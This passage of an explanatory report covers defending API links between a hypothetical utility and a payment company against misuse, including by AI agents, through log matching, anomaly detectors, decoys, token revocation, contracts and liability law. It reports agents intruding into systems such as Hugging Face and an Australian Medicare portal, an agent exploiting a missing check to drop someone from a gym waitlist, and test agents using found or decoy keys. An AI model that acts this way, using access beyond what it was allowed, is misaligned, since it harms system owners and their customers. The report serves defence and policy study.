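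The utility's log records the credential, network address and account for each request, and whether the server refused it. It doesn't record why the caller wanted the account. Only the payment company can find that out, from the tasks it gave its agent and the text the agent read. But if an intruder copies the payment company's token and uses it from another computer, those requests never pass through the payment company's systems, so that company's log looks normal.

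The two sides can detect the theft by comparing their logs. Suppose the payment company's software recorded 20,000 balance lookups yesterday, but the utility's server answered 20,548 under the company's name. Someone else probably made the other 548. The two organisations already match the daily payment file to the bank deposit, and matching a daily count of requests would take little extra work. If the company's own agent misbehaves, the counts will agree, so the two sides would have to compare the agent's task with the accounts it opened. For example, an agent with one dispute to resolve has no obvious reason to open 300 accounts.

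After the Drift theft, Cloudflare told other organisations that their security teams must have logs of traffic between third parties, but admitted that these can be hard to capture. Chandramouli and Butcher describe a more basic problem, that most organisations lack a complete list of their own APIs. Developers build some for debugging and never document them. Others have been replaced but stay switched on because a few callers still use them. The utility is unlikely to monitor an interface it has forgotten.

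### Signals of misuse

Nearly every sign of misuse also has a harmless explanation.

| Signal | How misuse could cause it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from a new network address | Someone is using a copied token | The payment company moved to new servers |
| More requests than usual | Someone is copying records | Bills are due tomorrow |
| Requests in an unusual order | A caller is exploring the system | The payment company updated its software |
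| Records outside the normal set | An agent has gone beyond its task | New customers have signed up |
| Repeated refusals | A caller is looking for a missing check | A certificate has expired |
| A bulk export | Someone is taking everything at once | An auditor asked for a full copy |
| A deleted export job | Someone is hiding a theft | A program tidies up after itself |
| Use of a decoy | Someone is trying whatever they find | An honest agent has strayed from its task |

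Early signals are the most useful. Cloudflare's intruders requested a list of everything in its Salesforce system one second after their first login, from an address they kept using for days. The main export came about 109 hours later. An alarm triggered by the deletion of the export job would have come after the data was taken.

Software can learn what order of requests is normal. *BacAlarm* (2025) describes a detector that measures how far a caller's sequence of requests departs from the usual ones, along with simpler features such as the number of different API addresses the caller uses. The payment company's app normally reads a balance and then posts a payment. If it started listing record types and counting customers, such a detector should flag the change, even if each request was permitted.

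Other checks look at the token. *Got Ya!* (2025) presents a test system that raises an alarm when a token appears twice or when the caller uses unfamiliar software. The first rule suits that system because the system creates a new token for every access. The payment company has to reuse its tokens, which last an hour, so the utility would instead look for the same token arriving from two networks. The second rule is weak on its own because callers supply the name of their software, and an intruder can copy it.

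Refusals can give useful information to an intruder as well as to the utility. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that if a server answers "not found" for some account numbers and "permission denied" for others, a caller can work out which accounts exist. The utility could give callers the same answer in both cases and record the actual reason in its own log.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a link carries a million calls a day, 100 of them misuse. A detector catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other calls.

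| | Calls | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 99 |
| Legitimate | 999,900 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,100 |

Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms are real, or 9%. Staff who investigate them will find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven. In general, if p is the share of calls that are misuse, d the share of misuse that the detector catches and f the share of legitimate calls that it flags, then:

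Share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching every case of misuse would raise the share of flagged calls that are real misuse only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Reducing false flags to one in 100,000 honest calls would raise it to 91%. When misuse is this rare, the utility gains far more from reducing false flags than from catching every case.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that it still holds and that the field has no clear idea how low the false-alarm rate needs to be. The problem can be much worse than in the example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.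 Overloaded analysts cope by switching off whole types of alert or skimming for the ones marked severe, so they can miss attacks that appear only in the other alerts.

The calculation treats each call separately, but misuse often comes in bursts. Suppose the utility groups each credential's calls into batches of 100 and raises an alarm only if the detector flags at least five in a batch. If false flags occurred at random, they would set off this alarm about once in four years. An intruder who made 100 calls in a row would almost certainly set it off. But harmless faults also come in bursts, because one software update can make every call look odd, so false alarms would be more frequent. And an intruder who spread the 100 calls over the day would probably not set off the alarm.

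### Regular links and ordinary-looking agents

The payment company's nightly posting job is easier to monitor than people, who log in from hotels, forget passwords and work late. The job connects from the same servers at about the same hour and makes one kind of request, so the utility can list what it does and raise an alarm for anything else. This should produce very few false alarms. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend giving jobs like this their own service accounts. This would also keep the job's traffic separate in the log.

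An agent makes the traffic on a link less regular. It might resolve one dispute with three requests and a similar one with thirty, so the utility has to allow for more variation or accept more false alarms. The payment company can reduce this variation by limiting its agent to a few fixed functions.

Misuse is hardest to notice when the caller stays within the normal pattern. An intruder who read an extra 548 balances a day would copy all 200,000 in a year, while adding less than 3% to the app's 20,000 daily lookups. Cloudflare believes that its intruders looked up the API's limits so they could stay below them and avoid detection. Comparing the two sides' request counts would reveal the extra requests, unless the intruder sent them through the payment company's own software. But if a misled agent issues one undeserved refund to a real customer, traffic monitoring has almost nothing to detect,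 so someone has to check the reason for the refund.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake record or credential that no honest caller has a reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to the security researcher Spitzner, who described decoy user accounts, files, database records and credentials.

Decoys are useful against slow copying. Suppose the utility adds 20 invented households to its 200,000 accounts. An intruder who reads accounts at random has a 64% chance of opening at least one decoy within the first 10,000 accounts and a 96% chance within 30,000, however slowly they go. At 548 accounts a day, they would reach 10,000 in 18 days. Decoys work only where honest callers look up one customer at a time, because a program that routinely fetches every account would open the decoys too. The utility also has to keep the invented households out of its financial accounts and mailings.

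Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against AI agents on an invented records service. In the first test, a small model ignored the decoys because it had already found a real key on a debugging page. Ghifiardi then put a fake key on that page instead, and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 for each version of the service:

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the model exported the records | Sessions in which it lost access |
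|---|---|---|
| Contains a real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a fake key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key was enough to prevent the theft. The fake key added an alarm that identified the caller, so the service could cut that caller off. For the utility, this means first searching customer notes for real passwords and deleting them, then perhaps planting a fake password.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an honest agent had a valid key in its instructions but used the fake key it found, and lost access. An ordinary program wouldn't do this. Use of a decoy is therefore strong evidence of misuse but not proof, and Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as blocking one caller for 15 minutes.

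Larger models may behave differently. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised, whereas *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents could skip systems they suspected were decoys.

### How often do organisations notice?

Most of the recent figures come from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about gaps in their defences.

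CrowdStrike looks for intruders in its customers' systems. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike* reports that, in the year to June 2026, the company screened an average of 14 million leads (pieces of possibly suspicious activity) a day and sent customers about 36,000 alerts. That is one alert for roughly every 142,000 leads. Each alert represents a likely malicious incident, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026).

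AI agents set off 2.5 times as many leads as people did in the first quarter of 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026). The figure covers activity on endpoints, such as employees' computers, so it is weak evidence about links between organisations. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) instead compares growth, stating that agents' leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of people's. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that the figure gives a sense of how widely AI is being used. If so, many of these leads probably come from companies' own agents doing ordinary work, and the figure is better evidence of a growing false-alarm problem than of more attacks.

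Surveys suggest that most organisations don't fully oversee the accounts their agents use. Netwrix, which sells identity security, surveyed 1,889 organisations and found that 76% did not fully govern or monitor non-human identities, which include agents' accounts (Summers, *2026 Data and Identity Security Report*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive adds that 41% let agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks. *AI Adoption Forces Trade-Off Between Speed and Identity Security* (THE Journal, 2026) reports on a survey for Delinea, another identity security company, in which 90% of respondents had at least one gap in their view of who or what holds access. The largest gap concerned machine accounts. The 90% includes respondents with only a single gap, so it is less alarming than it sounds. Sophos (2026) found that only 24% of organisations continually monitor for unusual login attempts.

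Netwrix also reports that 43% of organisations where AI had greatly increased the number of identities suffered a breach within a year, compared with 11% where AI had changed little. This doesn't show that AI caused the breaches. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the heaviest users of AI also take identity management the most seriously, so they may notice more breaches.

The least commercial survey is from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Sponsors paid for it but had no role in its design or analysis. *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026) finds that 68% of organisations detect attacks on identities within 24 hours and 55% contain them in that time. No single control on agents, such as approvals or audit trails, was in use at more than 40% of organisations. The exact percentages in all these surveys deserve little weight, but the surveys agree on the direction. None of the organisations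 that Claude entered raised the alarm.

### Slowing a caller, then cutting it off

Containment within 24 hours is too slow for many thefts. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, so the first response has to be automatic.

Throttling, or slowing a caller down, is a good first step because a false alarm does little harm beyond making some customers wait for their balance. If an intruder reads 50 balances a second and after ten seconds the server cuts the rate to one a second, the intruder has 790 balances after five minutes instead of 15,000. The utility could throttle on weak signals, hold refunds on stronger ones, and block a credential automatically only when someone uses a decoy. In Ghifiardi's test on Google's cloud, the service refused an attacker's valid token about 0.3 seconds after the attacker began logging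 in to a decoy, while all 100 requests from a legitimate caller succeeded.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends the same for access tokens. Some access tokens are self-contained, so the API server reads the permissions from the token itself without checking with the authorisation server. Such a token may keep working until it expires, even after the utility cancels the refresh token. The utility can make the API server check the token with the authorisation server on every request, which adds work, or it can issue access tokens that last only a few minutes.

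If an intruder has copied the payment company's credential for the nightly posting job, the utility also has to cancel that credential. Many organisations would struggle to do this quickly. In the survey by Netwrix (2026), 76% couldn't immediately revoke standing access that was no longer needed, and nearly 63% took one to three days to fix the risks they had identified.

### Warning the other organisation

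Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens three days before anyone told Cloudflare about the breach. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework lets one organisation's software automatically send breach warnings to another's. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the final version and two sets of standard messages in September 2025. Apple, IBM and Okta were among the early adopters.

In the invented example, it could work like this:

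1. The utility's software asks the payment company's for a stream of security messages, using an OAuth token to prove that it may have them.
2. The payment company discovers an intruder on its server. Its software sends a signed message that a particular certificate is no longer valid.
3. The utility's software checks the signature against the payment company's published key.
4. The utility applies its own rule, for instance to refuse that certificate and cancel every token tied to it.

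The messages can also go the other way, so the utility could warn the payment company about odd requests. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages, intended for "human or robotic users", for events such as a cancelled session, a changed credential or a changed level of risk.

The standard still fits people's logins better than links between servers. Its list of credential types includes passwords, certificates and phone codes, but not API keys or client secrets, so the two organisations would have to agree on their own names for those. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets minimum requirements so that different vendors' products work together. A product needs to support only one of three uses (cancelled sessions, changed credentials or devices that break security rules), so two products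 could comply and have no use in common. The profile was still under revision in September 2026, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

A shared signal also works only if someone notices the problem. An intruder who controls the payment company's servers might block its warnings, or send false ones to interrupt payments. The utility should act on warnings, but it should not assume the link is safe because none has arrived.

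### Disconnecting the link and repairing the records

If throttling and revocation aren't enough, the utility has to disconnect the payment company completely. As the CUSI outages showed, disconnection soon affects customers, so staff may hesitate unless they have practised it. The plan should name a person who can order the disconnection at any hour, and a deputy. It should also explain how to cut this link without cutting the bank's or the printer's, which is much easier if each has its own credential.

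The fallback needs to handle the link's usual volume of payments. If the utility receives 4,000 payments a day through the link and disconnects it for three days, it will have 12,000 to post. Entering them by hand would take 200 hours at a minute each. A better fallback is a daily file that the utility collects itself and checks against the bank deposit before posting anything, since a compromised payment company might send false entries. The utility would also take payments by phone and at the counter, and suspend late fees and shut-offs until it has posted the backlog.

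A rehearsal could be as simple as switching the link off for an hour on a quiet morning, which would show how long disconnection takes and what else stops working. Reconnection needs practice as well. After Cloudflare reconnected its outside services, it began replacing their secrets every week.

The utility must then undo the intruder's changes. Restoring last night's backup would also erase every genuine payment since then. If the billing system records the old and new value of each change and the credential used to make it, staff can reverse only the changes made with the stolen token. They still have to check for later effects, such as a bill sent to a false address.

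These repairs depend on a complete log. Ghifiardi's test service put a fingerprint of each log entry into the next one, so altering or removing an entry would break the chain. But someone who can replace the whole log can recalculate all the fingerprints. The utility should therefore keep a second copy of the log on a system that neither the payment company nor the billing software can change.

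## Who must secure the link, and who answers for an agent that crosses it?

Someone has to pay for that second copy of the log, and each side of a link can easily assume that the other is keeping one. If an AI agent then does damage, the hypothetical utility, the payment company and the agent's suppliers all have reasons to blame one another. Contracts and laws settle some of this in advance, but they are hard to apply to an agent that nobody told to break in.

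### Dividing the work

A sensible rule is to give each duty to whoever can carry it out. For example, the utility can't inspect the payment company's servers, and the payment company can't add a missing check to the utility's API. In the table, the agent's operator is whoever sets its task and gives it access. That could be the payment company or one of the utility's customers.

| Party | What it controls | Main duties |
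|---|---|---|
| Data holder (the utility) | What its system accepts | Check every request, limit permissions, keep its own log |
| Partner (the payment company) | Its own keys, staff and computers | Protect the keys, report thefts, give up access it no longer needs |
| Integration vendor (such as a shared billing platform) | Software that many utilities use | Keep customers' data and tokens apart, cancel unused links, warn every customer |
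| Agent's operator | The agent's task, tools and credentials | Limit all of these, record what the agent read and did, stop it when necessary |
| Model's developer | The model's training and testing | Reduce harmful behaviour, disclose known faults, contain its own tests |

One company often fills several rows. OpenAI was both developer and operator when its models entered Hugging Face, so it held both duties. If the payment company builds an agent on another company's model, the duties are split and may be neglected. The payment company may assume that the developer has trained the model not to overstep, while the developer assumes that its customers restrict what the model can reach.

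### What a contract can settle

A contract can cover details that no statute mentions. A claim for breach of contract usually doesn't depend on what anyone intended, which makes it useful when an agent oversteps by itself. The payment company can promise to answer for everything done with its credentials, whether by staff, software or an agent.

The contract should set a minimum standard of authentication and a date when old keys stop working. It should also state whether the payment company may use agents on the link. A complete ban is hard to enforce, because an agent on a shared key can look like the old payment program. It's probably better to allow agents that the company registers separately, list the functions they may use, and require notice before the company adds another. The same terms should bind any subcontractor whose agent does part of the job.

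Logs need their own clause because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, the party responsible for an AI incident may hold the main record of it and check that record only when something unrelated prompts a search. The utility could require the payment company to keep records of its agents' instructions, actions and approvals, and to hand over the relevant part within a day of a request. Keeping logs for thirty days would be too short, since Anthropic found a January intrusion only in August. A year seems a safer minimum, although the logs contain customers' data and need protection themselves.

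The notice period in a contract should begin when the partner suspects a problem, since proof may take weeks. The notice clause should also give a phone number that someone answers at any hour. Lowenstein Sandler suggests asking whether agreements require notice of incidents that begin at a vendor and spread to the customer, even when the customer has no direct relationship with that vendor. For the utility, this would include a breach at the company that supplies the payment company's agent.

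The utility also needs a clear right to disconnect the link on reasonable suspicion, without owing damages if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Otherwise its managers might consult a lawyer before having the link switched off.

Liability caps can undo much of this. Suppose a theft exposes the data of all 200,000 customers, and the utility spends $6 per customer on letters and a call centre, or $1.2 million in total. If the contract caps the payment company's liability at a year's fees of $300,000, the utility must pay the other $900,000. A small utility may not be able to negotiate a higher cap with a large vendor, but it has the most bargaining power before it signs. The contract also doesn't bind outsiders, such as an AI developer whose test agent gets into the billing system.

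### Which laws reach a billing link?

The best-known supply-chain rules for the US power grid probably don't cover billing. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the organisations that run the high-voltage grid. Its standard CIP-013 requires them to plan for risks from vendors when they buy certain computer systems. The plan must cover how vendors report security incidents, disclose flaws and tell the company when one of their staff should lose access. But the standard applies mainly to systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the grid within 15 minutes, and only to those with a high or medium impact, so an ordinary billing system falls outside it. Even for the systems it covers, CIP-013 doesn't require companies to renegotiate existing contracts, and it doesn't cover whether vendors keep their promises.

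NERC has no authority over water utilities. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their financial infrastructure, and to review the assessment every five years. This requirement covers billing, but the Act doesn't specify how a partner must log in.

The EU's NIS2 directive is broader, covering most medium-sized and large energy and water suppliers. It applies to the systems they use to operate or to provide their services, which should include billing. These utilities must manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Even if the intruder came in through a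 payment company, the utility must report what happened to its own services.

NIS2 also makes senior managers responsible. The law firm Ropes & Gray's guide, *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*, explains that management bodies must approve and oversee the security measures, and that failures can lead to severe penalties. For the most important organisations, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 takes effect through each country's own law, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing one.

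A separate EU rule, Implementing Regulation 2023/1162, governs access to electricity metering data. It divides the work among named roles. One body holds the data, another manages customers' permissions, and an "eligible party", such as an energy services company, receives the data. Customers can give permission and withdraw it, much as they can with Green Button Connect My Data. The regulation requires access to be transparent and non-discriminatory, so a data holder can't shut out a company merely for competing with the holder's own services. It has no special rules for AI agents, and it doesn't cover water bills or payments.

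### Guidance is not law

Guidance on agents is more specific than these laws, but nobody has to follow it. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on a concept paper about how to identify and authorise software agents, an early step towards practical guidance.

Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), warns that poorly governed AI systems can open new routes for attack through excessive access, untrusted inputs or automated actions without safeguards. Its advice for critical infrastructure, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, recommends giving accounts used by internet-facing services only the privileges they need, and collecting and promptly analysing their logs. According to Digital Watch's *Australia’s ASD outlines AI opportunities and risks in cyber defence*, the agency also wants organisations to assess a vendor's fallback mechanisms and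 dependence on its own suppliers before buying AI security products.

A utility can make guidance binding on a partner by naming it in the contract. Guidance may also influence what a court considers reasonable. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects UK authorities to increasingly judge an organisation's security against what was technically possible and commercially available at the time. If so, a static key that was acceptable in 2015 becomes harder to defend each year.

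### Intent and authorisation

Computer-misuse laws were written with human intruders in mind, and liability under them usually depends on what somebody knew or intended. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, examines how the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), might apply to agents. As of July 2026, the firm knew of no criminal case under the act involving an agent that broke into a system by itself.

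Its three scenarios apply easily to the payment company. If a manager tells the agent to break into the utility's archive, the agent is only a tool, and the manager's intent should be enough for liability. If the manager instead tells it to clear the backlog by any means, liability depends on whether a break-in was foreseeable. Deliberately not learning how the agent works may not help, because US courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. If nobody could have expected the agent's behaviour, criminal intent is much harder to prove.

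Companies may find it increasingly difficult to claim that nobody could have expected an incident. Alston & Bird note that earlier incidents, ignored warnings and excessive permissions could all count against an operator. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere are now public, so this defence is weaker than it was a year ago.

Authorisation is a separate problem because the payment company's agent has a valid token. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access under the CFAA by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not merely by using permitted access for an improper purpose. If the token allows changes of address, an agent that makes them for a bad reason may not have exceeded its access. The Court left open whether a limit written only in a contract counts. Narrow permissions therefore help the utility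 legally as well as technically, because they define which requests the server should refuse and give clearer evidence of what was off limits.

A customer's consent may not be enough to authorise an agent's access either. Perplexity, an AI company, offered a browser agent that shopped on Amazon with customers' own logins, and Amazon sued. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that this access could be unauthorised despite the customers' consent, because Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which was on hold in July pending an appeal. If the reasoning is upheld, a utility that wants to keep an agent off its link should cancel the agent's credential and tell the operator in writing that permission is withdrawn. The reasoning could also let a company with a large customer base exclude rival services, which the EU's metering regulation tries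 to prevent.

### Four candidates for responsibility

Civil liability depends less on intent, but it can still be hard to decide who pays. Nemko Digital's *Autonomous AI Agent Hacks Gym Website in First Known Australian Cyber Attack* (2026) describes a man who asked his agent to book a gym class. The agent used a missing authorisation check to remove another person from the waiting list. Legal experts named four parties who might be liable: the user, the developer of the agent software, the developer of the model, and the operator of the vulnerable booking system. Australian courts haven't tested the question.

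The user can be held responsible because he chose to use an agent and would have benefited from it. But he asked only for a gym class, and could hardly have predicted how the agent would get it. That excuse is weaker for a business, such as a payment company that gives an agent access to 200,000 accounts, because it can test the agent first, restrict its tools and buy insurance.

The developer of the agent software decides which tools a model gets and whether it must ask before an irreversible step. In the gym case, a confirmation prompt might have saved the other person's place. But the software in that case, OpenClaw, is open source, so users can change it, and its developers may never learn how anyone uses it.

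Model developers know most about how their models behave. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), makes this point when it calls for developers to provide information promptly. They can also fix a fault for every customer at once. But a developer can't see every system its customers connect to a model, and may not know that "edit account" was available when it should not have been. The argument for holding the developer responsible is much stronger when it was running the model itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in their tests.

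Some people also blame the owner of the unprotected system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian Medicare portal. In *OpenAI’s Australian Medicare Breach* (2026), the security company Netragard blames both the victim's weak security and OpenAI's "sloppy harness", meaning the software and controls around the model. The owner is often the only party that can add the missing check, and a criminal could later exploit the same flaw that an agent found. If owners were never held responsible, they would have less reason to look for flaws.

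But weak security on a link doesn't give an agent permission to cross it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the company's models accessed the government's websites in unauthorised ways. The person who lost a place at the gym had done nothing wrong, and should have a remedy even if the gym's software supplier and the agent's user disagree about who was more careless.

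In some cases it isn't clear that there was a break-in. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of an incident at a health agency in Victoria, where agents found an exposed key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it can't tell how much of this the agency meant outsiders to see, because that depends on the agency's access policies. An owner that leaves a key in public and has no written policy will find it harder to argue that the access was a break-in.

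These claims are compatible. A practical arrangement would make the operator pay the victim first, then let the operator recover a share from a developer or system owner whose carelessness contributed. The victim can usually identify the operator from a credential, but can't be expected to work out whether the fault lay in the model or the software around it. Alston & Bird report that a recent California law generally stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously.

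### Nearly three months without a warning

Liability rules help after the damage is known, but in the Medicare case the victim didn't know about it for nearly three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates each step from emails and messages tabled in parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs the portal.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
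| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have shortened only the second stage. With a 72-hour limit, the email would have arrived by 15 August, still 57 days after the intrusion. Only better monitoring of the agent could have shortened the first stage. The government was partly responsible for the third, since staff checked the public inbox once a day and took about 36 hours to open the email. PM&C call OpenAI's timing and method inadequate, but find that the government's procedures weren't designed to recognise such a novel incident.

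OpenAI waited because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after the wait, the notice was incomplete. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement that Gibson reproduces later that month lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A utility that receives such a notice should replace any exposed passwords at once, whatever the first version says.

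In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) suggest sending a simple notice first and a thorough report later when a fast, full report would get in the way of repairs. They also show how little existing AI laws require. California, New York and Illinois oblige developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face break-in arguably met none of the categories in full. An agent that copied 200,000 water balances would probably fall even further short.

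Ordinary data-breach laws may not fill the gap. Every US state has one, but many apply only when a name is taken together with something such as a Social Security number or the details needed to use a bank account, so a list of names and water bills might not qualify. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about threats and flaws with one another. A utility isn't a member, so it can't rely on this agreement to learn that an agent has been in its systems.

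### New duties and the FTC's inquiry

Australia plans to go further. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting them created no new duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose large penalties.

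*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven choices in designing an incident reporting system, including who receives reports, whether near misses count and whether reporters stay anonymous. Australia's review favours exploring protections for companies that report promptly. These protections would encourage disclosure, but if they kept reports confidential from an affected utility, it might still not know which passwords to change.

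The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The offence would depend on what precautions the company took, so a court would not have to find intent in a machine. The Taiwanese news article *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026) compares it with Britain's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people acting for it. The Australian offence would go further because it would not require an underlying crime such as bribery. The EU instead relies on fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its rules on general-purpose AI models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that the leading companies are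 too rich for fines to work. The difficulty with a criminal offence is deciding which steps are reasonable, because developers can misjudge their own models, as the Claude incidents showed.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing consumer protection powers. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands don't establish that either company broke the law. The FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, so it may be comparing what the companies promised with what their models did. That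 could protect people who buy AI products, but a utility whose billing system an agent enters may never have bought anything from the agent's developer.
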